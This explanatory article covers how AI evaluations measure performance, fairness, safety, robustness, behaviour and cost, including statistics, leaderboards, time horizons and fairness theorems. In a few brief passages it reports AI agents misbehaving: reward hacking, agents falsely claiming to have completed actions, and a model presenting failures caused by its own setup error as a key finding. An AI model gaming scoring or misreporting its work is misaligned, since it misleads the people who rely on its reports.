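# What AI evaluations measure: performance, fairness, safety, robustness, behaviour and cost

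## What does an AI evaluation measure?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of how an AI system behaves. Evaluators give the system a set of inputs, score what it produces and summarise the scores, usually to help somebody decide whether to release the system, buy it, restrict it or send it back for more work. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines evaluation as measuring and anticipating the behavioural properties of AI systems and their effects on society "to inform decisions about their use". This definition excludes interpretability research, which studies a model's inner workings rather than its inputs and outputs.

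The survey sorts evaluators' goals into six indicators: performance, fairness, safety, robustness and reliability, behavioural features, and cost. A system may do well on one indicator and badly on another in the same conversations, so readers can't interpret a score of 88% without knowing which indicator it is for and how the evaluators obtained it.

### Items, outputs and scores

The smallest unit of an evaluation is the test item, which is one question, problem or request. For a chatbot, the item may be an exam question and the output a single letter. Agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps, also need a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns. Evaluators always test the model and scaffold together. Models read and write text in tokens, which are chunks about the size of a short word, and providers usually charge by the token.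 Outputs vary from run to run, so evaluators often run each item several times.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, distinguishes two kinds of evidence from an agent's run. The transcript contains everything the agent wrote and every tool it called. The outcome is the state of the environment after the run. For example, a booking agent may end by confirming a reservation when the airline's database holds none.

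Evaluators then score the output. They can use code to compare an answer with a key or look up a row in a database, have people read and grade the output, or give it to a second language model, called a model judge, with grading instructions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, and 17.1% on model judges. Model judges scale well to free-form text, but they have known biases. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) lists preferences for whichever answer comes first, for longer answers, and for text from the judge's own model family.

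The choice of scorer can change the result a great deal, and a scorer that gives consistent verdicts can still be wrong. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) scored the same 2,160 simulated airline and retail service runs in several ways. A model judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's check of the final database on only 56.2% of runs. Among 120 runs that two people labelled by hand, 11 contained a database change that the company's policy forbade. The judge passed 10 or 11 of these, depending on what information it had, and a judge built on a stronger model passed 6. A crude rule, which compared whether a change should have happened with whether one did, caught all 11. However, 11 cases is a small sample, and the rule needed the benchmark's answer key, which a live service doesn't have.

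A benchmark usually means a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, so every system faces the same test. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system behave badly, changing their approach as they go. Developers publish results of both kinds in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. The meaning of "evals" is less settled. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), people in industry mostly use the word for benchmark tests, whereas Burden and colleagues reserve it for work on safety, much of it red-teaming. Burden and colleagues also point out that the EU's AI Act uses "evaluation" both for measuring capabilities and for identifying risks.

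### Indicator, metric and construct

An indicator is the property that evaluators want to learn about. A metric is the formula that turns recorded outputs into a number. Evaluations often also have a construct, an underlying property such as reasoning ability that nobody can observe directly and that the metric stands in for. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems that Bean and colleagues use as an example, the indicator is performance, the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the key.

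A score is only as informative as the link between the metric and the construct. A model that had memorised the GSM8K answers, for example, would score 100% without reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures its intended construct, and only 53.4% of the articles in the review included any evidence for it.

A metric can also mark a success as a failure. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved a flight-booking problem by finding a loophole in the airline's policy. The benchmark scored the run as a failure, although the customer ended up better off than under the expected solution. The metric got this run wrong if the construct is skill at solving customers' problems, but it may well have been right if the construct is doing what the airline meant its policy to achieve.

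### Six indicators from one set of runs

Anthropic's guide sketches a test for an AI agent that handles refund requests. The agent must verify the customer's identity, keep the refund to 100 or less, send a confirmation and finish within ten turns, while a model judge grades its empathy and clarity. Suppose a shop extends this test to 40 requests, 30 that its policy allows and 10 that it forbids. The testers write four versions of each request, combining two customer names that suggest different ethnic backgrounds with either tidy or typo-ridden English. The agent handles every version five times in a simulated shop, which makes 40 × 4 × 5 = 800 runs. The testers can use these runs to measure all six indicators.

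The survey defines *performance* as the system's ability to complete tasks successfully. The testers count the runs in which the agent paid a refund that was due or refused one that wasn't. If there are 700 such runs out of 800, the success rate is 87.5%.

A *fairness* evaluation measures how differently the system treats demographic groups. The policy allows a refund in 600 of the runs, 300 under each name. If the agent pays 264 times under one name (88%) and 246 times under the other (82%), the gap is six percentage points. The requests are otherwise identical, so the gap comes from the names or from chance. An agent can also offer different groups different amounts. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) describes a complaint-handling test that records the discretionary goodwill payment an agent finally offers, which a tester could compare across groups.

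In the survey, *safety* covers manipulative or toxic content and other harmful outcomes, whether a malicious user provokes them or they arise from the system's own design and behaviour. In the refund test, the obvious harm is a payment that the policy forbids. Suppose the agent makes 10 such payments in the 200 runs where it should refuse. The testers would also search all 800 transcripts for another customer's address, or for a claim that a refund has gone through when it hasn't. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models ordinary business tasks, including refunds. False claims about actions or records were the most common kind of violation, found in 290 of 2,304 answered runs.

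*Robustness and reliability* form a single indicator, which covers how far factors unrelated to the task affect the system's behaviour and how the system fails when it meets anomalies and edge cases. Typos are one such factor. If the agent succeeds in 364 of 400 runs with tidy English (91%) and 336 of 400 with typos (84%), the typos lower its success rate by 7 percentage points. Because each of the 160 request versions is run five times, the testers can also count how many the agent handled correctly every time. If it managed 112, that is 70%, well below its 87.5% success rate across all runs.

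The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability and robustness separately. Reliability means consistently performing the intended function under the conditions for which the system was designed, and robustness means behaving *safely* in a wide range of circumstances. Under these definitions, a drop in correct refunds caused by typos would be a robustness problem only if it made the agent unsafe.

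*Behavioural features* are traits such as preferences, tendencies and reasoning patterns. The testers might record how often the agent offers store credit before cash, transfers the customer to a person, or gives in after a third complaint. They don't need an answer key. A shop may want to know that its agent apologises in every second message even if it hasn't decided whether that is good or bad.

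*Cost* can be monetary, environmental or ethical. Monetary cost is easy to log as tokens, time and price. If the 800 runs cost $48, each costs 6 cents, and each correctly handled request costs just under 7 cents. Electricity use doesn't appear in a transcript, so the shop would have to get it from whoever runs the model. Ethical cost is even harder to measure. Burden and colleagues don't give a measure for it, and they say they left moral questions such as consent over data and the dignity of data workers out of their analysis because evaluation papers so rarely report on them.

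Other lists use different categories (HELM, a benchmark suite from Stanford University, has seven metrics), and the survey's own categories overlap. Each of the 10 forbidden refunds above, for example, is both a performance failure and a safety failure. The survey therefore allows a single evaluation to have several indicators. Recording them together can reveal differences between models that one indicator alone would not show. Sadon and colleagues graded the same runs for violations, correct work and cost. Amazon's Nova Pro and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had similar violation rates, 23% and 22%, but Nova Pro did its task correctly in 30 of 122 answered runs and GPT-6 Astra in 88 of 123. The total cost was $22 for Nova Pro and $125 for GPT-6 Astra. People confirmed the violations, but code alone graded the correct work, so the comparison of correct work is somewhat less reliable.

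### Four ways to summarise the results

An evaluation would ideally describe how a system behaves on every possible input, but evaluators have to summarise its behaviour on a sample. Burden and colleagues distinguish four ways to summarise it.

The most common summary is an aggregate, such as the 87.5% success rate. Another is an extreme, such as the largest sum the refund agent wrongly paid out. An extreme can also be a best case, such as the highest score over many different prompts, which evaluators use to estimate what a model could do under favourable conditions. A functional summary relates results to some feature of the input. Suppose the agent succeeds in 95% of the 400 runs where it must check one policy rule, 85% of the 240 where it must check two, and 72.5% of the 160 where it must check three. The overall rate is still 87.5%, but the shop can now predict how the rate will change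 if its policy gets more complicated. Finally, evaluators can inspect the runs by hand and describe what they find. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluators, recommends reading the transcripts of failed or odd runs in particular, since misread instructions and formatting errors may not show up in a total.

The same guidance suggests mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk. If the agent mishandles an ordinary request, the customer writes again and the shop loses a few minutes. Multiplying the average loss per request by the number of requests gives a decent estimate of the total. But if the agent gives a customer's address to a stalker, handling other requests well doesn't offset that harm. Malicious users also don't send a random sample of requests. Once somebody finds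 wording that makes the agent pay out, they can use it repeatedly.

But worst cases are hard to find. Suppose the agent discloses a customer's address once in every 1,000 conversations. The chance that 800 independent runs contain no disclosure is 0.999<sup>800</sup>, or about 45%. A shop with 100,000 requests a month would still have about 100 disclosures. This is one reason red-teamers search for failures instead of waiting for them, and why, as the survey stresses, a search that finds nothing doesn't establish that a system is safe.

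The division isn't strict. Safety researchers also report averages, such as the violation rates that Sadon and colleagues measured, and an average can be the wrong summary of performance. El Filali and Bedar argue that an agent that fails intermittently may be unacceptable even if its average score looks strong.

### What evaluation papers concentrate on

Burden and colleagues annotated more than 125 papers by their goals, methods and research culture, and sorted them into six paradigms, or styles of evaluation. The table gives the most common indicators and summaries for each paradigm.

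| Paradigm | Papers | Share | Usual indicators | Usual summary |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Benchmarking | 72 | 57% | Performance | Aggregate |
| Evals | 13 | 10% | Safety, fairness | Extreme, aggregate |
| Construct-oriented | 15 | 12% | No characteristic one | Functional |
| Exploratory | 18 | 14% | Performance, behaviour | Aggregate, manual inspection |
| Real-world impact | 4 | 3.2% | Cost, fairness, performance | Aggregate |
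| Test, evaluation, verification and validation | 10 | 7.9% | Safety, robustness and reliability | Extreme |

The counts add up to 132 because a few papers belong to more than one paradigm. Construct-oriented researchers borrow from psychology and try to infer an underlying ability from the pattern of a system's answers. Exploratory papers test a specific hypothesis, for instance that a model that learns "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". Researchers who study real-world impact run trials in which some participants have AI help. In the last paradigm, which comes from software engineering, researchers seek guarantees, mostly for systems such as self-driving cars.

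Most of the sample therefore consists of performance benchmarks. But NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an announcement from the US standards agency, notes that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective. Cost is a characteristic indicator in only one paradigm, the one with four papers. The table lists only the most common values, so some papers in other paradigms may also have measured cost.

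The 57% describes only the papers that Burden and colleagues collected, not benchmarking's share of all published evaluations, let alone of companies' unpublished tests. They chose the papers themselves, aiming for variety and favouring the previous five years, and they warn that benchmarking may be over-represented because the field currently focuses on language models. Raters could also disagree about where a paper belonged.

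## How is performance measured?

Evaluators choose a performance metric largely based on whether the right answer can be written down in advance. An arithmetic problem has an answer key, while a legal memo can only be better or worse than another. For a long software project, the most informative measure may be how long a person would have needed to do it.

### Accuracy and sampling error

Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of items. Scoring a model this way assumes that the answer key is right, that all items matter equally, that a nearly correct answer deserves no more credit than nonsense, and that a correct answer shows knowledge. On a test with four options per question, a model that can reliably answer 60% of the questions and picks at random on the rest will score about 70%, because a quarter of its random picks will be correct.

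Even if all of this holds, the score depends on which items happened to be in the test. If the items are a random sample of n from a larger pool, and p is the model's accuracy on the whole pool, then:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 70% accuracy, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points for 50 items and 2 points for 500, so ten times as many items reduces the error by a factor of only about three. Roughly 95% of such tests will give a score within two standard errors of the true accuracy. The 50-item test could therefore easily give anything from 57% to 83%, and the 500-item test anything from 66% to 74%.

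Many leaderboards are small enough for sampling error to matter. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave models 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites, with 63 runs per model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in 58 runs, and Claude Fable 5 succeeded in 57. That difference of one run is 1.6 percentage points, and the standard error is at least 3 points, so the difference is too small to rank these models by accuracy.

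Repeating the same tasks reduces the error less than the formula suggests. The refund agent described earlier succeeded in 87.5% of 800 runs, and putting n = 800 into the formula gives an error of 1.2 points. But the shop wrote only 40 different requests. If all 20 runs of each request had the same result, n would effectively be 40 and the error 5.2 points. The true error is probably in between. More runs would measure the agent's success rate on these 40 requests more precisely, but they wouldn't measure how well it handles what customers ask next month.

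Comparing two models on the same items measures the gap between them more precisely, since hard items lower both scores together. Suppose model A scores 70% and model B 66% on the same 500 items. If we treat the scores as results from separate tests, the 4-point gap has a standard error of 2.9 points and could well be luck. But suppose A solved 40 items that B missed, B solved 20 that A missed, and they agreed on the rest. Comparing them item by item then gives a standard error of only 1.5 points, which makes A's lead fairly convincing.

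### Rubrics and preference ratings

Essays, charts and research plans have no answer key, so graders often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a good output should meet. The score is the share of criteria met, sometimes with more weight on the important ones. The graders can be people or model judges, with the biases already described.

In a rubric score, strength on one criterion makes up for weakness on another, though in practice it often doesn't. A legal memo that meets 19 of 20 criteria but reaches the wrong conclusion scores 95%, even though it gives the client bad advice.

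Graders may also find it easier to say which of two outputs is better than to score either one. Evaluators can turn many such choices into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a strength s and assumes that

P(A beats B) = s<sub>A</sub> / (s<sub>A</sub> + s<sub>B</sub>)

The Elo system, which comes from chess, puts the same idea on a more convenient scale. If a system's rating is R and its strength is 10<sup>R/400</sup>, the formula becomes

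P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

*Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported ratings from AA-3D, a leaderboard with 55 tasks in building interactive 3D scenes. Claude Fable 5.2 had 1,271 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had 1,204. On the standard Elo scale, a 67-point lead means Fable 5.2 should win about 60% of their direct comparisons. The 95% intervals (1,246 to 1,297 for Fable 5.2 and 1,176 to 1,232 for Sonnet 5.5) don't overlap, so the lead is unlikely to be noise.

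The formula uses only the differences between ratings. Adding 100 points to every system's rating changes no prediction, so a rating of 1,271 doesn't show that a system is good enough for any purpose. The formula also assumes that preferences are consistent. If graders prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of ratings can reproduce their choices. Graders may also prefer an incorrect answer, particularly if it is fluent and they can't check its facts.

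### Comparison with human experts

Comparing AI work with human work gives the score a fixed reference point. In the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis, human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the AI's work at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. The newer models also had stronger scaffolds, so the improvement isn't due to the models alone.

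How well a model performs relative to humans depends on which humans it is compared with. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report results on Slay the Spire, a strategy video game. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at base difficulty, but at the hardest setting the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, won 20%, against an estimated 85% for top human players. Comparing the models with casual players might have given a very different impression.

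### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses human experts to measure the difficulty of tasks rather than the quality of the output. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans take to complete tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR times tasks and tests models on them. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. If it has no reliable timings for a task, it estimates the length. METR then chooses a scaffold for the model, adjusts it on a small separate set of tasks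 and runs the model six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write it is

P(success) = sigmoid(k(log<sub>2</sub> h − log<sub>2</sub> t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the predicted chance of success is 50%. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and k is 0.6. A four-hour task is one doubling longer, so the predicted success rate is sigmoid(−0.6), or 35%. For a half-hour task it is 77%. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which for this model would be 24 minutes.

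A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so an insider might finish much sooner. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and substantially worse when people judge the whole result.

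The estimates get less precise as models become able to do more of the tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January but noted that the suite still had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the figures for how long humans take are more often guesses when the tasks are long. In March METR (2026) fixed an error in its statistical model, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite it was using.

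Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the horizon of models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a human working week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. In January, METR estimated the doubling time at 196.5 days, about six and a half months. Some of the difference may come from the new tasks and the choice of period as well as from faster progress.

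The update also included work that code can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that models designed new AI evaluations in one exercise, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long time horizon on checkable tasks is therefore poor evidence that a model can do a week of research planning.

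### Item response theory

The time horizon assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, drops this assumption and infers each item's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Its standard formula is

P(correct) = sigmoid(a(θ − b))

The symbol θ (theta) is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. When θ equals b, the model has a 50% chance of success. The item's discrimination, a, is how sharply that chance rises with ability. Nobody can observe these quantities, so the scale is called "latent". A program searches for the values that best explain all the recorded answers at once.

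A model with ability θ = 1 has a sigmoid(1.5 × (1 − 0)), or about 82%, chance of correctly answering an item with difficulty b = 0 and discrimination a = 1.5. If the difficulty rises to 2, the chance falls to 18%. If the difficulty stays at 0 but the discrimination is only 0.5, perhaps because the item's wording is ambiguous, the chance is 62%, and a correct answer is weaker evidence of ability. The formula is close to Bradley-Terry, with an item in place of the opponent.

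Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, applied item response theory to METR's time horizon measure, using results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Over most of the range, the time a task takes people predicted well how hard it was for AI, but difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The time horizon can still be useful, but equal multiples of it needn't be equal amounts of progress.

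### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI uses a similar approach to merge many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It treats each benchmark as a single item with its own difficulty and slope, and gives each model one capability score. Models don't all have to take the same tests. If models A and B both took a mathematics benchmark, and B and C both took a coding benchmark, B's results allow A and C to be compared. Overlaps like this also let new, harder benchmarks extend the scale after models have mastered the old ones.

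Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records a switch to a Bayesian model on 4 November 2026. The model produces a range of plausible values for each score, which Epoch expects to give better-justified uncertainty estimates.

Putting models on a single scale assumes that they differ mainly in one general ability, which can hide differences in specific skills. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives an example. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on a version built only from software engineering benchmarks, Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. A software company that chose the model with the higher overall score would have chosen the weaker one for its purposes, at least by this measure. These scores don't show whether tests of reasoning and knowledge differ in the same way.

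The sizes of the gaps between models on the index are harder to interpret than the models' order. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does. If Lewis is right, a rise from 160 to 165 might be a larger or smaller improvement than a rise from 150 to 155. The index can still rank models, but claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down assume that its units are equal.

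### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch has also tested models on work that its own staff do. Mantell and Stewart describe the October 2026 round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and got about as much context as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task, without human help. Epoch's staff graded the results by hand.

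*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% on the rubric. It stresses that a score of 65% means a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these outputs if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A rubric can still award points for the rest of such a report, even though the error undermines its main conclusion.

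In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the index. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

A model can therefore lead the index and still fall short of what Epoch expects from a person. This is partly because the index compares models with each other, so a model can rank first without being good enough for a particular job. Another reason is that most benchmarks use tasks with checkable answers, whereas Epoch's staff also graded choices such as what to put in a chart and how to interpret a result. In October, models did better on well-defined coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. Two models could be equally good at well-defined tasks, and so tie on the index, but differ considerably on open-ended work.

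Such differences between models are hard to establish with so few tasks. In a round of 11 tasks, like October's, a single task going from complete failure to complete success would raise a model's average by 9 points. Suppose a model's scores have a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks. Its average over 11 tasks then has a standard error of 7.5 points, and the gap between two such models has a standard error of nearly 11 points if their scores vary independently. Two models could easily finish 15 points apart by luck. Comparing them task by task could shrink the error, but with one attempt per task it is hard to tell a weak model from an unlucky run. Bad luck is less likely to explain why all six models fell short.

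The ranking of the models may also depend on whose work they are tested on. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested recent models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although it did badly at software engineering. So Epoch's results are decent evidence that a model can lead a general index without being ready for a particular job. They are much weaker evidence of how well models do "real work" for other employers, who would learn more from a small test on their own tasks.

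### Why a score can mislead

A large, well-graded test can still give a misleading score. One cause is contamination, where test items or their solutions leak into a model's training data. If a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's problems by itself but has memorised the answers to a random fifth of them, it will score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%. Adding more items of the same kind would shrink the standard error but not the extra 8 points. Developers can also train a model specifically to do well on a benchmark, even if no items leak.

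Evaluators can keep their items private, as METR does with some of its tasks, or write new ones. The game Slay the Spire came out nearly a decade ago, so models could easily have learned about it. Epoch's researchers therefore also tested them on the sequel, released in 2026. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. Its success in the sequel makes it unlikely that its results came only from what it had learned about the original. It doesn't rule out that this knowledge helped, because the sequel's hardest setting is easier.

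Benchmarks can also saturate, which means that the best models answer nearly everything correctly and the benchmark can no longer separate them. OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench. A better model could gain at most 2 points on the first and nothing on the second. In item response theory, the information a question gives about ability is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the chance of a correct answer. A question that a model gets right 98% of the time therefore gives about one-thirteenth as much information as an equally discriminating question that it gets right half the time.

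Mistakes in the answer key also matter more when scores approach the maximum, because they can account for most of the answers still marked wrong. Such mistakes aren't rare. Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October. It verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

Harder tests postpone saturation. When *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced its benchmark, the best model scored just 12%. But replacing mastered tasks can make scores misleading. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its work test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. An average over the remaining tasks therefore understates how much of Epoch's original set of tasks AI can do.

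Weak prompting or scaffolding can make a capable model look incapable. The model may misread the required format, lack a tool it needs or run out of tokens before it finishes. Its score then shows what it achieved with that setup, and it might achieve much more with a better one. METR tries to limit the problem by adjusting its scaffolds on separate tasks and checking whether each model had enough tokens.

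The scaffold can have a very large effect on the score. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Fortune (2026) reported that the benchmark's creator, the ARC Prize Foundation, confirmed that figure when the model had a particularly powerful harness, another word for a scaffold. With the standard harness, Astra scored 63%. The higher score is a better guide to what Astra can do with good tools. Comparisons with models that also used the standard harness are fairer with the lower score. Whether the benchmark is saturated also depends on the harness, since Astra missed over a third of the available score with the standard one.

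## How is fairness measured, and why do its definitions clash?

To measure fairness between groups, evaluators first have to decide what should be equal. Most of the standard definitions of fairness come from research on classifiers, which sort people into categories such as "likely to repay" and "likely to default". The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a tool from Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica concluded in 2016 that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, and Northpointe disagreed. The two sides were using different definitions of fairness, so their figures didn't contradict each other.

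### Three definitions for classifiers

Suppose a tool labels each defendant high risk or low risk, and the court later finds out who reoffended.

*Demographic parity* holds if the same share of each group gets the high-risk label:

P(high risk | group A) = P(high risk | group B)

This definition does not depend on who reoffends, so a tool that labelled a random 30% of each group high risk would satisfy it. Chouldechova (2017) considers it suitable for employment and admissions, where the law may require equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime (*Fair prediction with disparate impact*).

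*Equal error rates* means that both of these rates are the same in each group:

FPR = P(high risk | did not reoffend)

FNR = P(low risk | reoffended)

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders who get the high-risk label. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders who do not get it.

*Equal predictive value* means that the high-risk label is right equally often in each group:

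PPV = P(reoffended | high risk)

If this positive predictive value (PPV) is 80% in both groups, a judge can expect four in five people with the label to reoffend, whichever group they belong to.

ProPublica compared error rates and found that, among defendants who didn't reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk label. Northpointe compared predictive values and found them about equal for the two groups. In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues count at least six kinds of fairness.

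### Why the definitions clash

Chouldechova proved that a tool with equal predictive values can't also have equal error rates if the groups reoffend at different rates. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. In a group of N people, the tool correctly labels pN(1 − FNR) reoffenders high risk, and wrongly labels (1 − p)N × FPR other people high risk. The PPV is the share of these labels that are correct, so the ratio of wrong labels to correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. This gives

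(1 − p) × FPR / (p × (1 − FNR)) = (1 − PPV) / PPV

and therefore

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The only exceptions are extreme cases, such as a tool whose high-risk labels are never wrong.

For example, suppose the tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 500 people reoffend. The tool labels 400 of them high-risk, and since one in five high-risk labels is wrong, it also mislabels 100 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 20%. In group B, 200 people reoffend. The tool labels 160 of them high-risk and mislabels 40 of the 800 people who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 5%. A non-reoffender in group A is therefore four times as likely to be labelled high-risk as one in group B. Demographic parity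 fails too, since half of group A gets the label but only a fifth of group B does.

The court could lower the false positive rate for group A to 5% and keep the group's PPV at 80%. But the tool would then label 25 non-reoffenders and 100 reoffenders as high risk, so it would miss 80% of group A's reoffenders instead of 20%.

Chouldechova's data cover 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate were equal for both groups, these base rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was higher because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

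Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about three fairness conditions for scores that are probabilities rather than yes-or-no labels. Calibration within groups means that, for example, 30% of the members of each group who score 30% reoffend. Balance for the positive class means that reoffenders have the same average score in each group, and balance for the negative class means the same for non-reoffenders. A scoring method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

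Let p be a group's base rate (the share who reoffend), x the average score of its reoffenders, and y the average score of everyone else in the group. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)y = p(1 − x). If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0).

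When base rates are equal, a method can meet all three conditions by giving everybody the same score, so this exception isn't always useful. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even coming close to meeting all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem also applies to human judges, because it doesn't depend on how the scores are produced.

### Which definition should give way?

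Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately make no recommendation, but they explain the appeal of each condition. Without calibration, the same score would mean a higher risk in one group than in the other, which would give judges a reason to treat people with the same score differently by race. Critics of ProPublica defended COMPAS on similar grounds. The case for balance is that, without it, non-reoffenders in one group would get higher scores on average than non-reoffenders in the other, despite having done nothing to deserve them.

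Chouldechova calculates how unequal error rates affect the penalties people receive. If a high-risk label brings a longer penalty, non-reoffenders' average penalties in the two groups differ by the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. In the example above, if the label adds 12 months, non-reoffenders in group A serve on average 1.8 months more than those in group B.

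The choice of fairness definition should probably depend on what happens to people with the label. If the court detains them, a false positive can take away somebody's freedom, which is a strong reason to care about error rates. If they get help with housing or addiction instead, false negatives may matter more, because they leave people without that help. Enforcing a fairness rule can also make the tool less useful. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) found in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* that this trade-off can be large in the Broward County data.

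The base rates are also open to dispute, because reoffending in such data usually means a new arrest, not a new crime. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing. The formula still holds for recorded arrests, but equal predictive value is then a weaker defence of the tool, because its labels predict arrests equally well across groups but may not predict crimes equally well.

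### Language and dialect gaps

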